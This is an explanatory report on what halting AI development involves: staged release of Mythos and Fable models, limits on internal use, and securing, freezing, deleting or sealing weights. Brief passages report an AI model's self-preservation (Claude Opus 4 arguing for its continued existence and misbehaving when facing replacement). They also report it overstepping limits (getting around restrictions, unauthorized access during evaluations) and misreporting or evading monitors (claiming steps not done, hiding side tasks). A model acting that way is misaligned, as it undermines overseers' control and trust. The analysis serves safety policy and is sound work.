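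Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to such abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, neither had any other developer. One week later, it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Anyone may use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

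Access to the restricted configuration, at first limited to a list of about 50 organizations, also widened within six months. In August, the company built the configuration into a product that scans customers' code, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. Since October 6, security professionals with any paid Claude plan have been able to apply for one of three levels of access covering Mythos 5.1, under rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

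### What withholding leaves running

In April, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for safety reasons and kept a powerful hacking tool from nearly everyone who might have bought it. This counts as halting if the word means interrupting a normal commercial step.

Withholding or withdrawing a release does not halt AI development. Anthropic staff kept using Mythos Preview to train other models, and its successor came out nine weeks after the announcement. The Seoul pledge rules out both development and deployment in extreme cases, whereas Anthropic kept developing models and deployed Mythos Preview to outside customers. Anthropic had not invoked that pledge, however, and presented the restriction as a way to put cyber defense first. The June withdrawal went slightly further in one respect, because the government's order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By the company's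 account, American staff could still use both models.

Much of the confusion comes from phrases such as "general availability", which in software means that any customer can sign up. A model that is not generally available can still have 200 organizations as users, some with hundreds of thousands of employees. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview uses "release" in two ways. One passage reports a decision "to release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote says "the model has not been released". Under California's SB 53, giving the partners access would presumably count as deployment because they are third parties.

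The wording also affects risk analysis. Anthropic left external use out of its analysis of harm by a misaligned model because the model had no general access. Having few users does lower that risk, but the partners maintain software that much of the world depends on, so a model that sabotaged their code could do more damage than one that misbehaved for a million ordinary subscribers.

When a company offers one model in several configurations, it can also be unclear whether the model has been released. After June 9, Mythos 5 was restricted, but the public could use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5. The South China Morning Post's headline, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), described this as a public release of Mythos. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two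 as the same model with different safeguards. If a stop clause prohibits release of "the model", a company could argue that a configuration with more filters complies. Counts of Mythos users may also miss people who use it inside another product, such as a security scanner.

A restriction may also be brief. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, but expected to widen access within weeks. A clause about withholding would therefore need to specify how many people outside the company may send requests to a model, directly or through another product, with which safeguards, and until when.

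### A head start for defenders

Supporters of staged access would answer that a complete halt to release is the wrong goal. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD might still be there for somebody else to find. The independent developer Willison accepted the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

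This is a good argument for giving defenders access before the public, but its strength depends on how many flaws they fix. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer has written a patch and users have installed it, and Anthropic acknowledges that verification, disclosure and patching are now the bottleneck. The 10,000 figure is the number of flaws found, whether or not they were fixed, and somebody could steal the details of any that remain unpatched.

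Access was also narrow. About 200 organizations had the most advanced tools, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest models. Choosing widely used software first is sensible because a patch to Linux also protects people outside the program, but it does less for a hospital that runs its own old software.

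The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. Three months after Anthropic's forecast, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and likewise limited it at first to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

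## What would restricting a developer's own use of a model involve?

When a developer withholds a model from customers, its own staff can keep using it, and almost everyone at an AI company now uses AI for work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's average lawyer or recruiter produces more than 85 percent of their AI output with Codex, an agent originally built for writing code. In the research department, median use in June 2026 was 56 times its level seven months earlier. A clause restricting internal deployment therefore has to state which uses it covers.

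### What a ban would stop

A complete ban would stop every use in the table. The last column gives the case a developer could make for keeping each one.

| Internal use | What the model does | Case for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Write, test and repair the company's software, often unattended | Weak for research code, stronger for urgent security fixes |
| Automated experiments | Set up small training runs, watch them and analyze the results | Weak, unless the experiment is about safety |
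| Producing training data | Write examples from which a later model learns | Weak: this passes the model's abilities on |
| Grading other models | Score another model's attempts, or check its work for errors | Mixed: some graders are themselves safeguards |
| Safety tests | Serves as the subject of the test | Strong: nobody can test a model without running it |
| Staff chat | Answers questions and drafts documents | Moderate: the model can change little by itself, but researchers can ask it for ideas |
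| Contractors' access | Answers outside workers who compare its replies or try to make it misbehave | Strong for safety testing, weak otherwise |

A ban on use "by employees" might not cover all of a developer's own use of a model. Anthropic, for example, finds workers through data companies to choose between answers and to attack its models, and these workers might not count as employees. The ban might also leave out grading, in which one program calls another and no employee has to be present.

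Some internal uses protect the developer. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads each proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If a ban suddenly stopped Anthropic from using the reviewer, the company would have to find more human reviewers or accept more bugs, unless an older model could do the job.

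### Two reasons to restrict internal use

One reason to restrict a developer's own use of a model is that the model may do something harmful. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists three ways internal use differs from a customer's use: the company may run the model in a different configuration, give it privileged access, and assign it higher-stakes tasks.

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training in response. Its monitoring software found attempts to get around a restriction, usually to finish an assigned task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it covered. A company whose agents produce a million responses a day could still have almost 100 such attempts daily. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception in this monitoring. It judged the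 overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for its previous models.

The other reason is speed. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views of AI's role in AI research. Some observers expect full automation, followed by rapid gains that leave people less able to understand or control the results. Others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

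Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the research. Each software improvement would make them better researchers, so they would make the next improvement sooner. Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows unless something else, such as more chips, keeps it going.

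The two reasons call for different restrictions. A developer worried about harmful actions can take away the model's access to important systems, watch it closely and let it continue with research. If the worry is speed, the developer has to stop the research itself, even if the model behaves perfectly in a fully sealed sandbox. Letting staff chat with the model carries little risk of harmful actions, but it could still speed up research, depending on what the researchers ask.

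### How much of the work AI already does

If AI does little of the research, restricting a developer's own use of a model will not delay the next one much. The leading companies have published figures on how much AI contributes, but the figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its research department, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports on the company's November update. Google DeepMind's assessment is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives its main numbers.

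| Developer and date | Figure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude wrote more than 80% of new code | Lines added to the main codebase that software could trace to Claude; gaps in the tracing make this an undercount |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | A typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code, whatever their value |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Total running time of agents, in eight-hour days, against the research staff's working time |
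| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | People stepped in during over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | An AI classifier's reading of work sessions; the hours are what a person would need |
| Udinmwen, on OpenAI in November 2026 | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks | Tasks completed without human help |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% of code changes needed a person | Changes that a human steered or contributed to |
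| Google, October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration | Progress of AI research as a whole, including the trend of an internal capability index |

The large multiples are a poor measure of the pace of research as a whole. OpenAI's figure includes all the time an agent spends running, even if it runs all night and produces nothing useful. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even if coding were eight times faster, the rest of the work would limit the overall speedup, an effect that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding had taken half the time needed to develop a model, the whole process would now take 1/2 + 1/16 of its former time, making it about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the process would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem, because people cannot review code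 as quickly as Claude writes it.

Google's results are consistent with this. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the capability index was still rising at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. On November 29, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. In the article, that term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than full automation. AI may have contributed a lot without changing the trend by October, or the trend may have changed since, but the interview included no measurement that would show which.

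The agents' abilities are also uneven. By Udinmwen's account, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Original research seems even harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test measured invention directly, which counts of code do not, but it was a single comparison and the results are early.

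A ban on internal use would therefore greatly inconvenience a developer and slow it somewhat, but on the evidence to October, the developer would probably still make most of the progress it otherwise would. That could change quickly. METR titled its latest capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A ban on one model also leaves the others available. When OpenAI restricted its model Astra in August 2026, it found that researchers moved much of the freed computing power to other models.

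### Before and after the first internal use

Little public information exists about how long developers use models internally before release. The gap was roughly six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview, and there is an informed guess for GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI chart shows that the median researcher's daily spending on agents, at customer prices, rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the steep rise in late July began when staff received the model. OpenAI had released Astra by September 6, when Willison made this guess, so the gap would have been at most about six weeks.

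These intervals depend on which dates one chooses. The six weeks for Mythos Preview end at the announcement, when some partners already had the model. The general public waited 15 weeks, until the release of Fable 5. Either way, a safety test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use.

Anthropic used to let staff run a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much. Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its agent tools and restricted it to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) then ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They searched for harmful behavior with automated conversations, in some of which they suppressed the model's awareness that it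 might be in a test. They also replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, and checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed a combined recommendation before lifting the restrictions.

The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and the model refused to help steal weights even under pressure. But it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead.

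The most concerning behavior appeared only afterward, in monitored internal use, as IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also emphasizes. Anthropic explained that its automated tester had trouble imitating very long sessions, that a small group of users could not reproduce the variety of real work, and that a one-day deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Rare behavior is also unlikely to appear in a small sample. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, testers who examine 1,000 sessions have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and they would need to examine about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance.

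Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use. A longer review would help, but no test group can match the variety of uses across a whole company. A developer could therefore widen internal access gradually, as in a staged release, starting with sandboxed tasks whose results are easy to undo. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, which should catch some problems before staff start using a model.

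### Thirty researchers and ten thousand agents

Many rules apply only to internal use above some vague amount, and it isn't obvious what to count toward that amount. Google's framework refers to "large-scale" internal deployment, and California's SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively".

A developer with 3,000 researchers and 50,000 chips might finish a model, worry about it, and restrict its use to 30 safety researchers. Those 30 could still run 10,000 agents around the clock to look for flaws in the model's behavior.

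| Measure | Amount | Is it large? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 of 3,000 researchers, or 1% | No |
| Agents | 30,000 agent-workdays every day, or 1,000 for each researcher | Yes: over 300 times OpenAI's average in August |
| Compute | 1,000 chips (2%) if each chip can serve ten agents; 10,000 chips (20%) if each serves one | Perhaps |
| Permissions | Anything from reading copied files in a sandbox to changing the training code | Depends on the access granted |

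The developer could truthfully call this a small pilot because few staff are involved. It could also truthfully say that the pilot involves more than three times as many agents as all 3,000 researchers would use at OpenAI's August average.

Counting agents also has problems. Agents start other agents to help them, and a programmer can often divide the same work among ten agents or give it all to one. Some agents spend most of their time waiting for an experiment to finish. Chips are easier to count and harder to disguise under another name, but the agents' experiments may use more chips than the agents do. If each of 10,000 agents trains a small model on one chip, the experiments need another 10,000 chips, which a rule limited to inference would not cover.

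What agents are permitted to do hardly depends on how many are running. Ten thousand agents that can only read copied files might be less dangerous than one agent that can change the code that trains the next model. Even an accidental deletion by that agent could matter more than anything the others do.

The choice of measure depends on what the rule is for. The number of staff using the model affects the risk that an employee misuses it, the model's permissions affect what it could damage itself, and the computing power used for research affects how soon the next model arrives. A workable clause might apply, for example, if more than 100 staff use the model, if it has any ability to change training systems, or if the research uses more than 1 percent of the company's chips. These numbers are arbitrary, but two people applying them to the 30 researchers would reach the same answer.

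### Oversight and the exemption for safety research

Most proposals would let internal use continue under supervision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, was an early attempt at a full set of rules. It focuses mainly on two scenarios. In one, a misaligned model working on AI research gradually slips out of human control. In the other, a small group gathers power using systems that nobody outside knows about. The report recommends that companies extend their developer frameworks to internal use, write down who may use which systems for what, and set up a body to oversee this. It also recommends that they share information with selected outsiders and prepare emergency plans with governments.

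Later work focuses on disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* objects that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. When a public product goes wrong, users notice and the company often fixes it, but outsiders can't see how a model is used internally. Charnock and colleagues discuss what companies should disclose about internally used models, and Delaney and colleagues discuss how to report the risks. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. A government can hardly order a halt to internal use it doesn't know about, though disclosure alone doesn't stop that use.

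A stricter rule that stopped internal use would face the objection that safety research needs the strongest models. This is partly true, because researchers cannot learn how a new model behaves by studying an old one, and Anthropic found the worst behavior of Mythos Preview by using it. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 provides some evidence for that second claim. Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of this gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen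 the problem and the scoring rules.

But the same result could help a developer train a more capable model. Reliable supervision by a weak model is useful for safety, but it also lets developers train a strong model on tasks that people cannot grade well. An exemption for "safety research" could therefore allow much of the work that the ban was supposed to stop. The exemption could also be very large. OpenAI says that tests of safety and security improvements used most of the computing for its RL experiments with Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6, 2026.

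It would help to distinguish studying a new model from using it to do research. Testers have to run the new model to learn how it behaves, but they can usually do so in a sandbox. An older model that the company already understands can do the research, though more slowly. If the 30 researchers used such a model for their 10,000 agents, the new one would need to run only in the tests. Where the older model isn't good enough, the clause could allow the new one to do safety work too, but require separate approval before anybody uses its findings or code to train a more capable model.

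## What does it mean to secure, freeze or delete a model's weights?

A developer can stop training a model, withhold it from customers and restrict what its own staff do with it, and still have the weights on its servers. It then has to decide whether to secure them, freeze them (leave them unchanged) or delete them. Company frameworks concentrate on security. METR compared twelve frameworks and found promises about weight security in eleven and conditions for halting development in eight.

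### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes a system that could probably withstand a certain class of attacker, and includes the measures of all lower levels. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in.

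| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of all copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
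| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each carry out over 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

The hardware limits at SL4 work because weights are large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If data can leave the machines at only one megabyte per second, a thief would have to copy undetected for 23 days to get the whole model. The same connection can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, enough for a lot of ordinary use. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte each, which makes the model somewhat worse, would need only about six days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are effective and whether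 legitimate users could tolerate them. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. In a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack by the equivalent of a thousand experts spending years and up to $1 billion. They would keep weights in enclaves, small groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

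Strict security therefore slows development even if nobody intends a halt. It can also be a condition of a partial halt, as it was when OpenAI paused some work on its model Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stronger weight protection and encryption among the controls that the paused work had to meet.

### How well developers protect their weights

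In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as the source for the reported rating.

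That is thin evidence for an exact level, but other evidence points the same way. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on internally used models, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gave an older, admittedly rough guess of slightly above SL2 for OpenAI.

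At SL3, a determined foreign intelligence service might well be able to steal a withheld model. Its government, which had made no promise not to run the model, could then run a copy even if the developer kept its own promise.

Even perfect weight security would not stop people from misusing a model through its normal access channels. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, though nobody took any weights. Bloomberg may have reported the same episode that April. Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called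 distillation. In September, Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to do this with Claude, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### What freezing forbids

A freeze rules out further pretraining, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning of a model, including training that would make it safer. If users discover a new jailbreak, the developer can't train the model to resist it, but can put a separate classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

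Freezing a model's weights forbids little beyond changing them, and running a model does not change its weights. A released model is therefore normally frozen between updates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, but kept it available to paying customers. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A developer can also copy frozen weights onto ten thousand more chips, or give the model better tools and more attempts at each problem.

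Some kinds of training would also literally comply with a freeze. In low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power, engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. If one part of the model is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million, the adapter might consist of two grids, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000, which the program multiplies together and adds to the original. The adapter has only 320,000 weights, about 0.3 percent as many as the original grid, but it can change the model's behavior considerably. Engineers already call the original weights "frozen" when they train this way. A developer could also copy the weights and train the copy. To prevent both, a stop clause would have to forbid training anything that starts from the frozen weights or attaches to them. It should also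 specify whether compressing the weights counts as changing them.

The main benefit of freezing a model's weights is that testers can keep working on the same model while a regulator or a company's board decides what to do. If training continues, their findings go out of date. Access to the model can be restricted separately in the meantime.

### Deleting every copy

The trillion-weight model would fit on a portable drive. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it typically also contains, for each weight, a more precise four-byte copy and the optimizer's two running averages, at four bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes.

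A developer that saved such a checkpoint every 33 minutes for 54 days would write about 2,360 of them, totaling some 33,000 terabytes. Developers normally erase most of them during training, but keeping just one a day would still leave 54 to delete, and the later ones might be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Erasing one copy of a model's weights is easy, but finding every copy is harder. An ordinary delete command usually just marks the space as free, so a careful engineer would overwrite the data, which takes a little over an hour for 2 terabytes at 500 megabytes per second. If the developer has encrypted the weights, it can destroy the key instead, which makes every copy that depends on that key unreadable at once. This fails if somebody has kept the key or an unencrypted copy.

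| What must go | Where it might be | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Training storage | They may have only a run name and a step number |
| Backups | Other buildings or archives | Software makes them automatically |
| Working copies | Inference servers, training clusters, cloud companies' data centers | Chips and local disks hold their own copies |
| Partners' copies | Testers, governments, customers who run the model themselves | The developer has to rely on the partner |
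| Research copies | Folders for old experiments, employees' computers | There may be no central record |
| Modified versions | Any of these places | Fine-tuned, compressed and "helpful only" versions have other names |
| Distilled students | Any of these places, or products already on sale | Their weights differ from the original's |

*Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops. RAND warns that one poorly protected extra copy can defeat good security everywhere else, and one missed copy can likewise defeat deletion. If a developer has a 99 percent chance of finding each of 200 copies, and those chances are independent, its chance of finding all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Keeping a record of copies, as SL2 requires, and storing them centrally, as SL3 requires, would improve the odds considerably.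 A developer with poor security may therefore also be unable to delete its model.

The order also has to identify the right thing to delete. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so deleting Mythos 5 would also remove Fable 5, the public product. An order that mentioned only "copies" of the original model could leave models distilled from it in place. The developer cannot delete stolen copies, or copies that others have downloaded of weights it published.

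### What survives deletion

RAND notes that recreating a model's weights without stealing them requires computing power, training data and algorithms. A developer that has just deleted its own model still has all three. It also has the model's saved outputs, perhaps including millions of worked solutions, and can train a new model on them.

Rebuilding a model also gets cheaper over time. The 54-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example cost $162 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, the same result would take a third as much computation a year later.

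| When the developer rebuilds the model | Computing cost | Time on the same 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $162 million | 54 days |
| After one year | $54 million | 18 days |
| After two years | $18 million | 6 days |
| After three years | $6 million | 2 days |

The table leaves out the costs of later training stages, staff and failed attempts, and the savings from cheaper chips. It assumes that research on algorithms continues at its normal pace during the halt. If so, deleting the weights without banning retraining delays the developer itself by about two months. By the third year, many other companies could also afford the training run.

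An order could also cover data and code, but hardly what employees remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the security levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents and people. People can pass on some insights in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glimpse of a screen. Deleting the weights does more to stop outsiders, who would otherwise need only a stolen copy and enough chips to run it.

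### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models or algorithms. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained from data it should not have had. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and a review of FTC remedies by the law firm Locke Lord (2024) describe later cases.

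| Company and year | Data at issue | What the company had to destroy, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' information | Algorithms or equations that came even partly from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos in a storage app | Facial recognition models developed with them |
| WW International (Kurbo), 2022 | Children's personal information in a weight-loss app | Models or algorithms developed with the data |
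| Rite Aid, 2023 | Customers' biometric data | AI tools built with the data |
| X-Mode Social, 2024 | Location data | "Data products", including models |
| Avast, 2024 | Browsing data | Models and algorithms derived from the data |

Everalbum also had to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of people's faces) for users who had not consented, according to IAPP's *Tainted fruit*. In earlier cases the FTC had let companies keep technology built from such data. One commissioner, quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". The clause soon became almost routine. WW International had to delete any models built with data it had collected from children and pay $1.5 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine points out that models were not the real issue in the case.

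Little is public about how these companies showed that they had complied. FTC orders of this kind generally require the company to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it has destroyed the material. That may be adequate for a photo app, since a forgotten copy of a facial recognition model does limited harm if nobody uses it. An order to delete a dangerous model, such as one that can break into power companies, would need stronger proof, because a single forgotten copy would defeat the order's purpose.

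The FTC's wording solves the problem of derivatives, but it may cover too much. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. A similar order covering everything a company had developed even partly with a certain language model would include fine-tuned versions of that model and models distilled from it. It would probably also include the next model, if the developer had trained it on data the first one generated. Any software the first model had helped write would probably be included too, so the order might cover nearly everything developed at a company where AI writes most of the code.

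### Reasons to keep the weights

Investigators may need a model's weights after it has done something wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a British government test. Anthropic is analyzing the incidents in depth. Logs record what a model did, but with the weights an investigator can repeat the situation, change one detail and see whether the model acts the same way. Safety researchers can examine the weights for signs of the cause and look for the same signs in other models.

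The weights may also be evidence in court. A company that expects a lawsuit must normally preserve relevant material, so a developer that deletes a model after an accident could be destroying the best evidence of its own negligence. If the alarm turns out to be false, a company that kept the weights can resume without paying to train the model again.

Anthropic has also promised to keep weights for other reasons. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't cover unfinished checkpoints or unreleased models that had little internal use. Anthropic had earlier promised to delete weights under certain conditions. Storing 2 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month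 costs less than $500 a year, far less than keeping a model available to customers.

Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Retirement may also matter to the models themselves, if they have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic called this its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the test left it no ethical options. A model that expects to be stored rather than deleted may have less reason to resist a shutdown. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will reduce the problem, but did not report testing whether the promise itself has any effect.

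The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, calls them a good precedent but a doubtful way to benefit the models directly.

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom raises the objection that is more serious for a halt. He imagines a model with abilities so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down at once. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights. The promise's 2025 text has no exception for such a case, though a legal order to delete the weights would presumably prevail.

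The strength of this objection depends on how well the company can guard the weights it keeps. Keeping weights at SL3 looks reckless if a hostile government would spend $1 billion to obtain them. The case for deletion is weaker if the model is only slightly ahead of its competitors, because a thief could soon get a similar one elsewhere. Deleting it would deprive investigators of evidence for little gain in safety.

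### Sealed storage

A developer could delete every copy except one, encrypt that copy with a new key, and put the drive in a guarded room with no network connection and no machine able to run the model. The developer could protect this drive much better than its working servers, because a sealed model has no users who need a connection, and RAND was most pessimistic about achieving SL5 for systems connected to the internet. Someone could still steal the drive through bribery or burglary.

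The key needs protection too. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to divide a key among, for example, five holders so that any three can reconstruct it. The holders might be the developer, a regulator, a court, an independent testing body and a university. The key is the height of a quadratic curve at zero, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and therefore the key. With only two points, every possible key remains equally likely, because the method uses a special arithmetic.

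Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can recover it, reduces the risk of theft and of losing the key, which would in effect delete the weights. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing a share over ten years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder of the whole key. A thief with an independent 10 percent chance of stealing each share would likewise have about a 0.9 percent chance of getting enough of them. But if all five holders keep their shares on the same company's software, one flaw could expose every share, so the 0.9 percent estimate would be unreliable.

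Sealing shares the main weakness of deletion, because it works only if the developer has found all the other copies. It also slows research, since an investigator who wants to run the model would have to persuade three holders, work in an isolated room and leave the weights there. The holders could agree so often that the seal becomes a formality, or never agree, in which case the company might as well have deleted the model. A clause that allows sealed storage would therefore have to name the purposes for which the holders may open it, such as a court order or the investigation of a specific incident, and require them to reseal the weights afterward.

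How long a model's weights should stay sealed depends on whether other developers also halt. If they carry on, the sealed model will be ordinary within a few years, and guarding it will serve little purpose. But if they all halt too, it could remain one of the most capable models in existence, and the reasons to steal it would grow.

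## What do company frameworks commit developers to stop?

Competitors affect whether a company halts development and how long it should keep a halted model sealed. Anthropic used to promise to stop training under certain conditions, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI's framework still contains the instruction "halt further development", but OpenAI decides when it applies and writes the standards for ending the halt.

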